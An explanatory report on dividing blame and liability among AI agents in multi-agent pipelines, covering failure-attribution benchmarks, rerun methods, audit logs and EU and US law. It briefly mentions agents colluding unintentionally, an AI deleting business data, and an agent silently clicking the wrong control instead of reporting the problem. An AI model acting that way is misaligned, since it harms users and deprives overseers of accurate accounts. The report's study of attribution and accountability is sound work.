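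The fixed-sum view also causes trouble when one agent directs another. If O tells A to invent a revenue figure and A knowingly does so, dividing the blame would let each shift it to the other. If the sum isn't fixed, both can be fully responsible. If A instead had no way of knowing that the figure was false, A is less responsible because of that ignorance, not because O is also to blame.

Those who favour dividing blame reply that compensation has to add up to the loss, so someone must decide how much each party pays. But that is a question about payment, and two parties can each be fully responsible for a loss that only one of them repays. Another objection is that collective blame may not be divisible. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared it to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a measurable amount of each. They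 note that Cooper would probably reject allocating all of a group's blame to its members in such cases.

The choice also affects incentives, because sharing a loss weakens each agent's motive to prevent it, just as sharing output weakens effort. Assigning the whole loss to each agent restores that motive, but agents wrongly found at fault are then penalized much more heavily.

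## Finding the agent that caused a failure

Dividing blame by any of these rules requires knowing which agent made which mistake. After a real failure, an operator may have only a log of what the agents wrote and which tools they called. Failure attribution means reading that log to identify the agent and step at fault. This is slow work for people. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026) found that an expert needed about 31 minutes for runs that averaged 33 steps. Most research is therefore on whether a language model can do it.

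### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) formalizes this by replacing the action at step *t* with the ideal one and letting the agents continue from there. The decisive step is the earliest *t* for which this turns the failure into a success, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible.

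In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead choose the earliest step after which every feasible continuation would have failed.

The definitions give different results when a second agent should have caught the mistake. Suppose A misreads a revenue figure, and O is supposed to check the figure but misses the error. Under the first definition, A caused the failure, because correcting A's reading would have saved the report. Under the inevitability definition, O caused it, because the report could still have been saved until O missed the error.

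*SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that run long searches, would name A. Its judges are instructed to mark the decisive step where the wrong path began, even if a later agent could have recovered, because almost every failed run could in principle have been rescued later. This is also a problem for the inevitability definition, because failure is rarely inevitable before the final answer if "feasible" includes every output a language model might produce. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which agent was responsible for checking, so their annotators must know each agent's duties as well as its actions.

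### A failure with two causes

Suppose a research agent returns a wrong figure that no later agent can correct, and a coding agent then omits a check that the task requires. Either mistake alone would make the task fail.

| Rule | A errs and O misses it | Researcher and coder both err |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest correction that reverses the failure | A | Nobody |
| Earliest point where failure is inevitable | O | Researcher |
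| Shapley blame | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

In the double fault, the figure is wrong and the check is missing, and fixing either one leaves the other in place. *K* is therefore empty, and the first definition identifies no agent even though two made serious mistakes. The inevitability definition identifies the researcher, but only because the researcher acted first. An operator who relied on that result and fixed only the researcher could see the next run fail because of the coder.

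Shapley blame is again half each in both cases, so the shares alone don't tell the operator whether to fix one agent or both.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the first definition to failures that no single correction can reverse, by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most. This works when a grader gives partial credit, but on a pass-or-fail task, neither correction in the double fault makes any difference alone. *ASCon* (2026) suits this case better because it allows an answer to list several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps. However, *CoLFA* (2026), a method from November, still looks for one decisive step and one responsible agent.

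Chance complicates the example further, because the coder might remember the check on a second attempt. *Causal Agent Replay* allows for this by repeating steps and estimating how often the run fails. Suppose each agent makes its mistake in 30% of fresh attempts. Across fresh attempts by both agents, the task would fail 51% of the time, so the two actual mistakes raised the probability of failure by 49 percentage points. Shapley blame would assign 24.5 points to each agent and leave the other 51 unassigned.

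### Accuracy since 2025

Measurement of automated attribution started with the Who&When benchmark (2025), which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with human labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best reported accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Naming the agent is easier because a method can identify the right agent but the wrong one of that agent's turns, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

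Chen and colleagues built a newer benchmark from 220 failed runs of three systems. Its logs include the instructions and messages that each agent received, which Who&When mostly omits. A method that let GPT-4o look up individual steps found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Much of the improvement over Who&When therefore came from fuller logs. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, accuracy was 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step.

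Early mistakes were much harder to find than late ones in one of the three systems, Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The method found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effects of a bad plan may not appear until later work fails.

DCFA, published in September 2026, improved step accuracy on Who&When. It first lists suspicious steps and maps which later steps depended on them. A language model then estimates how correcting each suspicious step would change the result, without rerunning the pipeline. The table gives the average step accuracy across six models for DCFA and for ECHO, the best earlier method that Wang and colleagues tested.

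| Logs | Average length | ECHO | DCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically built systems | 8.7 steps | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Hand-built systems | 51.6 steps | 16.7% | 20.7% |

The best single result was 53.2% on the short logs and 24.1% on the long ones. DCFA also uses the correct answer to the task and took about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 for asking a model to read the whole log once. Another approach is to train a specialised model, such as the one with 8 billion parameters described in *AgenTracer*, which outperformed much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

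Some researchers avoid uncertain labels by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to some point, then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, which gives 12,326 runs with a known cause. This makes the labels more reliable, but because each run has only one injected error, the benchmark is a poor test of failures that involve two errors.

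High accuracy can also come from a pattern in the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always blaming the last step was correct for 88% of one set of airline customer-service runs and 96% of a retail set. A method's score shows an ability to diagnose failures only if it beats that rule.

### Rerunning with a correction

An operator can test a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and letting the pipeline continue. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, automate this in four steps:

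1. Split the log into trials, each beginning when the orchestrator makes a new plan.
2. Ask a language model to name a suspected mistake in each trial.
3. Turn that suspicion into a correction, either to the orchestrator's plan or to its instructions to a subagent.
4. Restore the pipeline to that point, apply the correction and run the rest three times.

The corrected runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on the two Who&When task sets, 27.5% on an easier set of general-assistant tasks and 49% on mathematics problems. By comparison, asking a model to criticise and revise the final answer fixed none of the failures in one of the Who&When sets. Correcting the run at the mistake helps because later agents can still change what they do.

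Reruns also expose wrong diagnoses. In one case, the model blamed a web-browsing agent for failing to find a file the agent had already opened. The agent followed a corrected instruction to open the file, but the task still failed, so Ma and colleagues rejected the diagnosis. Across the three sets of general-assistant tasks, reruns fully confirmed 15 to 35% of diagnoses and refuted 14 to 24%. Another 29 to 67% were inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the correction.

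One such agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool to do it. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could solve three previously inconclusive cases. Penalising the orchestrator for a bad instruction would have missed part of the problem, because the agent's developers had left out the tools.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. In the double fault, correcting the researcher's figure could appear to solve everything if the coder happened not to skip the check this time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for such luck by also rerunning from the same step with the original action, and scores each diagnosis by the difference between the two success rates.

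One study tested 13 models on 62 failures by single agents doing back-office work for a simulated retailer. Each model received the full log and could replace one action. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the control. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

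In one run, an agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models identified the email as the cause of the failure and rewrote it. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five when the original email was sent again. Another model identified the refund, one step earlier in the log, and changed that instead. None of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five in the control.

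Reruns need an accurate copy of the original situation. Canale and Soulis checked that every earlier observation matched exactly before applying a correction. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the papers on several other rerun methods, including DoVer, did not report how closely the restored runs matched the originals. They argue that a claim about why an agent failed should include evidence from a rerun or from an estimation method that reruns have validated.

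Even a well-controlled rerun can identify a useful correction to an agent that was not at fault. For example, a clearer instruction from O might help A work around a weakness in A's model. The rerun would show that O could have prevented the failure, but not that O did anything wrong. Ma and colleagues also found that several corrections could each repair the same run.

### How far annotators agree

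Accuracy on a benchmark means agreement with its labels, which are often uncertain. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 cases from Who&When and found the label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistakes. In five, poor coordination made it unclear which agent was responsible. In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

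It can be hard to tell whether an orchestrator or a subagent caused a failure. In one case, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The agent clicked an unrelated control instead of reporting the problem, so both made a mistake.

These doubtful labels greatly lowered measured accuracy. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. The low average therefore understates the model's accuracy on the clear cases, although it was still wrong in almost half of them.

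Agreement was higher in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where annotators saw the full logs and followed a shared definition. Before they discussed uncertain cases, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They later agreed on every label through discussion, which makes the benchmark easier to use but hides which cases were difficult.

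In and colleagues instead asked three experts to mark every step they thought helped cause the failure, without giving them a shared view of the correct strategy. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, only two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. One expert might object to an agent writing code before searching the web, while another would accept either order. We should also expect lower agreement when people can mark any number of steps.

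On this benchmark, models did much better than chance at ranking the steps that experts had marked. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look weak by accepting only one answer. This supports using models to list suspect steps for debugging, but it is much weaker support for penalising one agent, since a step can appear on the list because a single expert objected to it.

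Agreement among models also doesn't guarantee that a diagnosis is useful. Canale and Soulis measured how often each model chose the same step as the others and how well its corrections worked. GPT-6 Astra had the highest agreement, matching the most common choice in 87% of cases, but ranked eighth at repairing failures. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43.

### Penalising an agent or its vendor

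Suppose a method names the right agent 66% of the time, about the accuracy in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. In a pipeline with agents O, A and B, suppose it splits its mistakes equally, blaming each agent that didn't cause the failure 17% of the time. If A causes 80 failures out of 100, and O and B cause 10 each, the method will blame B about 22 times. Because B rarely causes a failure, about 15 of those verdicts will be wrong, making roughly 70% of B's penalties undeserved.

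Penalties can still discourage mistakes under these conditions, but they have to be larger. Causing a failure raises an agent's chance of being penalised from 17% to 66%, a difference of 49 percentage points. To deter mistakes as strongly as perfect attribution would, the operator would have to roughly double the penalty. An innocent vendor would then pay an average of about 35% of the original penalty each time another agent caused a failure. Careful vendors might charge more to cover that risk or refuse to join the pipeline.

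Totals over many runs are more useful than single verdicts. In this example, we can expect the method to blame an agent 17 times, plus 0.49 times for each failure the agent causes. A developer who knows those figures can work back from B's 22 verdicts to about 10 failures, much as averaging over many tasks gives a steadier measure of contribution. But this correction fails if the method makes different errors for different agents. The low accuracy for early steps in Magentic-One suggests that a method could keep missing bad plans however many runs the developer collects.

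A vendor that disputes a penalty will probably ask what its agent did wrong, and the evidence for the exact step is even weaker than the evidence for the agent. A model may identify a different step when given the same failure again. Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, and it identified the same step both times in only 74% of them.

A contract would also have to say which definition of failure applies. A definition based on the earliest correctable mistake would penalise A for a wrong figure but give O no reason to check it. The inevitability definition would penalise O for missing the error but not A for making it. If the operator wants both agents to be careful, the contract needs to give each its own duty and a penalty for breaking it.

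Wang and colleagues describe DCFA as a diagnostic tool, not an automated mechanism for judgement or accountability, and warn against relying on it without human oversight. That caution seems justified at these error rates. An operator can reasonably use a model's answer to decide which agent to inspect first, since a wrong guess wastes only some time. Before charging a vendor, the operator should at least rerun the failure with and without the proposed correction, and check whether the agent had the information and tools it needed to avoid the mistake.

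## Whether shares of responsibility support accountability

Even if the operator has made those checks and is fairly sure that A's error caused most of a client's loss, the client doesn't know who will explain what happened or who will pay. A is a program with no money, and its vendor could replace it with a different model at any time.

### Contribution, explanation and liability

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome and accept the consequences. Only a person or organisation can have this duty. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. Neither has to fall on whoever contributed most to the outcome. If O's operator promised the client a checked report, the operator owes an explanation and probably compensation, even if A made every error. The maker of a free PDF reader that garbled the filing may have contributed to the loss but owe nothing.

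*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that every party that makes its own choices be responsible for them. For example, an agent that uses a tool offered "at own risk" would be responsible for that choice. The agent's owner would have ultimate responsibility for it, which matters because the agent can't compensate anyone.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, to describe how hard it can be to hold any one official responsible for a government decision. Pipelines that span several firms make this harder because each firm controls and sees only part of the system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes several cases that ordinary legal tests handle badly:

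- A small breach spreads through agents that all behave properly, so no single event is close enough to the harm to count as its legal cause.
- Agents collude although nobody intended them to.
- An attacker combines components that each work as specified, so a claim based on a defective product fails.
- The harm is visible only in statistics over many runs, so no single case supports a claim.

Numerical shares seem well suited to accountability because they give each contributor a definite part of the responsibility. Defenders can argue that they show overseers where to look, make careless parties more careful, and settle who owes what.

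### Directing scrutiny

An operator that runs hundreds of agents can't read every log. If three agents account for most of the blame over a month, it makes sense to read their logs first.

Shares of responsibility can look more exact than they are. Suppose a method attributes 12 of 30 failures to agent A (40%) and 9 to agent B (30%). With so few failures, A's share has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from chance alone, so the order could easily reverse next month. The method will also have picked the wrong agent in some cases, but these mistakes do little damage if the operator uses the shares only to decide which log to read first.

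The choice of metric is a more serious problem. In the medical audit described earlier, the agents ranked in almost opposite order on accuracy and ethics, so whoever picks the metric also decides which agents get inspected. Reporting a separate share for each outcome makes that choice visible but leaves overseers without a single ranking to follow. Overseers who rely on shares can also overlook an agent that contributes little but could do great damage, such as one that only formats the final report. They therefore also need a list of what each agent can change, send or spend.

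### Deterring carelessness

A party that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on how the law divides the payment. Suppose A's and B's vendors can each spend 40 on checks, and the client loses 100 if either skips them. Courts often ask whether a loss would have happened but for a party's conduct. If both vendors skip their checks, the loss would have happened even if one of them had checked, so under this test neither pays and neither has a reason to start checking.

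Under the Shapley value, each vendor would pay 50, so A's vendor would save 10 by checking. B's vendor would then be the only careless party and owe the full 100, so it would check too. *Causation and the incentives of multiple injurers* (2021) finds that the but-for test can produce wasteful equilibria and that Shapley shares give the best incentives when the parties act simultaneously.

Agents in a pipeline usually act in turn, so this result doesn't carry over directly. An agent's Shapley blame can even rise when it improves the outcome, as happened when A ignored O's bad plan. Penalties deter only those who could have acted differently, and people with little control may end up with much of the blame.

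### Blame that shifts to users and victims

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. Each participant judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

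About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the AI was no longer an option, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. The deployer's share fell even though its own AI had contributed to the problem.

In 73% of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, which raises everyone's percentage when the AI is removed. After allowing for this, the victim or user still gained blame in 27% of verdicts. These cases involved one AI system rather than a pipeline, but they suggest that it is risky to give an AI agent a share without saying who will pay it.

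An operator can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that each agent's share belongs to the firm that runs the agent. Courts already assign an employee's share of fault to the employer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. The same rule would protect an employee who approves 500 reports a day and has no time to read them, but not a client blamed for trusting a report.

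### Settling claims with the Shapley value

Courts often have to divide a loss among several wrongdoers. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, treat this division as a cooperative game in which *v*(*S*) is the damage the parties in *S* would have caused without the others. They focus on harm that happens in stages, because it is then easier to work out what would have happened without a later party.

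Suppose A misreads a filing, and the client loses 30 on a trade. B then uses the figure in a forecast without checking it, which loses another 30. O sends the forecast to the client's bank without a required review, which adds a further 30. Without A's error there would have been no loss, and without B's there would have been no forecast to send. The Shapley value divides each stage equally among the parties whose faults led to it:

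| Stage of the loss | Amount | A | B | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Bank | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 55 | 25 | 10 |

If a court considers B's carelessness worse and gives it twice the weight of A's or O's, the totals become 47.5 for A, 35 for B and 7.5 for O. Ferey and Dehez argue that this weighted Shapley value matches the two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. The court first separates the loss by cause, then divides each part according to responsibility.

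They call a division "unobjectionable" if no group pays less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage it added. In this example, A could pay anything from 30 to 90 and meet both conditions. The division therefore depends mostly on the weights, which express the court's view of each party's conduct. The benefit is that the court must state that view and apply it consistently at every stage.

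The conditions conflict if two errors would each have caused the whole loss of 90. Each party must then pay at least 90, because its error alone would have caused that much, but also nothing, because its error added no damage to what the other had done. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, still use the Shapley value for such cases, and it assigns 45 to each party. These shares cover the loss, but either party could reasonably object to them.

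### What the records must show

All these calculations need evidence about who did what on whose instructions. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable unless it is auditable, meaning that it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct its actions, check them against the rules and assign responsibility. They propose two measures of how well a record preserves the chain of responsibility, which runs from whatever carried out an action back to whoever originally asked for it:

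- Attribution completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which the record shows the whole chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties in the chain that the record shows, counting back from the one that acted.

Suppose a search tool makes ten calls, each involving a chain of four parties: the tool, B, O and the client. If the log shows the whole chain for six calls but only the tool and B for the other four, completeness is 60% and depth is 3.2. A log that always stopped at O would have nearly the same depth, 3, but a completeness of zero. Someone who looked only at depth could therefore miss that none of the calls in the second log can be traced to the client who requested them.

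The log also has to include the right details. If it leaves out approvals, for example, nobody can use it to determine whether O had permission to send the forecast. It also needs protection from editing, since a vendor that keeps its own log could change it after a failure. Nian and colleagues rank this protection in four levels: none, records that nobody can delete or reorder, records linked by cryptographic hashes so that a change breaks the chain, and signed records that an outsider can verify.

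Keeping good records seems to add little delay. Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But it recorded which agent made a call more reliably than which agents had delegated the work, and assigning shares of responsibility depends most on the delegation records.

Another method hides a statistical signature in each agent's text so that an auditor can identify which agent wrote it without a log. It matched 82 to 87% of the text to the right agent in the main tests. When Nian and colleagues removed all agent identifiers, agent-level accuracy was only 22 to 24%. They used their own group's tools for these tests and haven't yet shown a complete audit of a deployed system.

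Records should also cover the decision to delegate. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, would grade an agent on its own work, whom it delegated to, and on what terms. If O chose a subagent with a long history of errors, O's operator would then share the consequences.

To compute a Shapley share, the operator needs saved states from which it can rerun the pipeline without each fault, so even a perfect log isn't enough on its own.

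### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems no amount of record-keeping would make a full division of responsibility legitimate. Their theorem concerns loops that include both people and AI agents. For example, A proposes a trade, a human trader edits it, O changes its plan in response and O's new instructions affect A's next proposal. They set four conditions:

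- Attributability: only those who causally affected an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share may exceed the probability that they could assign to the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach some minimum size.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The threshold depends on two kinds of autonomy, each measured from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is how much of the agent's beliefs the supervisor can't infer. An agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in the loop.

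The proof considers an outcome that only the *k* members of the loop can affect:

1. By attributability, only those *k* members can have a share.
2. Nobody in the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends on at least one agent that is hard to predict. By the foreseeability bound, no share can exceed 1 − Λ.
3. The shares therefore add up to at most *k*(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/*k*.

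With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a trading system has a Λ of 0.62, so the shares can add up to as much as 1.14. If Λ rises to 0.70, they can add up to at most 0.90, which leaves at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned. This contradiction doesn't depend on non-vacuity, although a high enough minimum share can lower the threshold.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 synthetic cases, each with five people, five AI agents and randomly chosen links and levels of autonomy. Responsibility went unassigned in every case above the threshold and in none below it. The program used the theorem's own formulas, so correct code was bound to produce this result. They acknowledge that the tests check only the model's internal consistency. Nobody has yet estimated these autonomy values for a working pipeline.

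### How much rests on the model

The foreseeability bound is much stricter than ordinary ideas of responsibility. If a driver takes a bend too fast, knowing there is a 5% chance of a crash, and crashes, the bound limits the driver's responsibility to 5%. The other 95% is left unassigned, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Courts ask whether a risk was foreseeable, and an unlikely risk can be foreseeable.

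The same example undermines the claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. The paper's proof assumes that the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1, but in the driver's case they add up to 0.05.

The second step of the impossibility proof also has a gap. It goes from a limit on how much information one member has about another's behaviour to a limit on how probable the outcome can seem. If a trading loop loses money on 95% of days, a trader who can't predict any of its moves can still expect a loss with 95% confidence, so high autonomy doesn't always prevent foresight.

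The threshold rises with the size of the loop. With Λ at 0.70, a three-member loop is above the threshold, but adding a fourth member raises the maximum total from 0.90 to 1.20. An operator could therefore bring its system below the threshold by adding a human who approves everything, even if that person foresees nothing and has little real control.

The proof also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. In practice, someone chose the models, wrote the instructions and decided to let the loop run. If these choices affected the loss, the people who made them can have a share of responsibility too, and the proof's first step no longer limits responsibility to the loop.

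The threshold also depends on the requirement that all responsibility be assigned. If only half has to be assigned, the threshold for a three-member loop rises from 0.67 to 0.83. Philosophers who think responsibility isn't a fixed sum would reject the requirement. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend it partly by citing joint and several liability, but that rule lets a victim claim the full amount from any of several parties, so the amounts they owe can add up to far more than the loss.

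The theorem is therefore weak evidence that any particular pipeline is beyond accountability. The concern behind it is reasonable, since it is hard to blame anyone for a loss that nobody could have foreseen. According to the paper, transparency can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But autonomy in the paper depends partly on how little the supervisor can infer, so a tool that makes an agent easier to predict can still help by lowering the agent's measured autonomy.

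### Alternatives to dividing the loss

An operator and its suppliers can decide in advance who will answer to the client, and leave any division of responsibility among themselves for later. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for long chains, where users can't reasonably check an agent several steps away. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain, or stop and ask for new authority from the human who requested the work.

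If O is a firebreak, its operator has to pay for the client's whole loss, since O has no money. The client can claim from that operator without knowing that A and B exist. This gives the operator a strong reason to choose and check its subagents carefully, but it may charge more to cover the risk. If O stops too often to ask for approval, people may also start to grant it without thinking.

Treating the pipeline like a firm also gives the client one party to claim from. A company that runs all the agents itself is already that party. Tomašev and colleagues suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that groups of agents will need similar legal and technical structures. If several companies supply the agents, someone would have to create the new entity and fund or insure it. Otherwise, the suppliers could avoid liability by using a shell company that can't pay claims.

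Under joint and several liability, the parties remain separate, but the client can claim the full loss from any one of them, and that party can then recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The difference matters most when a party can't pay. Suppose the client loses 90, and a court assigns 20% of the fault to O's operator and 40% to each worker's vendor, but B's vendor is bankrupt.

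| Arrangement | Client recovers | O's operator pays | A's vendor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Joint and several liability | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| O as a firebreak | 90 | 90 at first | What its contract requires |
| Pipeline treated as a firm | Up to what the entity holds | Its contribution to the entity | Its contribution to the entity |

The second row divides the bankrupt vendor's 36 among the others in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as much more common in modern American law than an equal split. The parties still need shares to settle accounts among themselves, but an error in those shares no longer reduces what the client receives.

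Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Critics might worry that jurors would invent fault for a wealthy company so that the victim could collect all the damages from it. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, explaining the rule raised the rate of verdicts that made the deployer liable by an estimated 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5), which rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. The rule also does not help victims who receive part of the AI's blame, because the court still deducts their share from the damages.

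Another option is to assign duties instead of percentages. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that each risk should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control it. An agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeded its authority or failed to keep logs, a platform for careless security, and an account holder for fraudulent instructions. Providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond. Assigning duties works well when one party clearly broke a duty, but if several did, a court still has to divide the loss or hold them jointly liable.

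### The law in December 2026

European law mostly assigns duties and joint liability rather than measured shares. The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, from deployers, which use it. A deployer or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider must then usually cooperate with the new provider and supply information.

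Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on what information and technical access they will give. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this duty. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions for use, arrange human oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties have not yet taken effect, and the Act doesn't specify how to divide compensation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define an agent either, so a firm has to work out whether its subagent counts as a system or a component.

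The revised EU Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products, including software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The victim can hold the maker of a defective component jointly and severally liable with the maker of the finished product. A company that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but one that only uses it generally doesn't.

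The directive also gives developers a reason to keep good records. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant fails to, the court presumes the product was defective.

But only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury or for damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. A patient injured by a medical pipeline could claim, but a company that lost money because of a wrong revenue figure could not. The company would have to rely on its contract with O's operator or on national negligence law. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on negligence claims involving AI.

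In the United States, whether a defendant pays only its share of the damages depends largely on the state. Some states use joint and several liability, some use several liability, and others apply the joint rule only to a party whose fault passes a threshold such as 51%. Nguyen and colleagues found no US jurisdiction that had enacted strict liability for AI products. Colorado's 2026 law comes closest to using numerical shares. When an automated system materially influences an important decision and someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law, the court determines the relative fault of developers and deployers and divides responsibility accordingly.

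The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defects. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the system.

Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle by contract most of how responsibility is divided between them. That is harder when an orchestrator chooses its subagents during the run, because its operator needs terms with every vendor before the orchestrator can safely call that vendor's agents.
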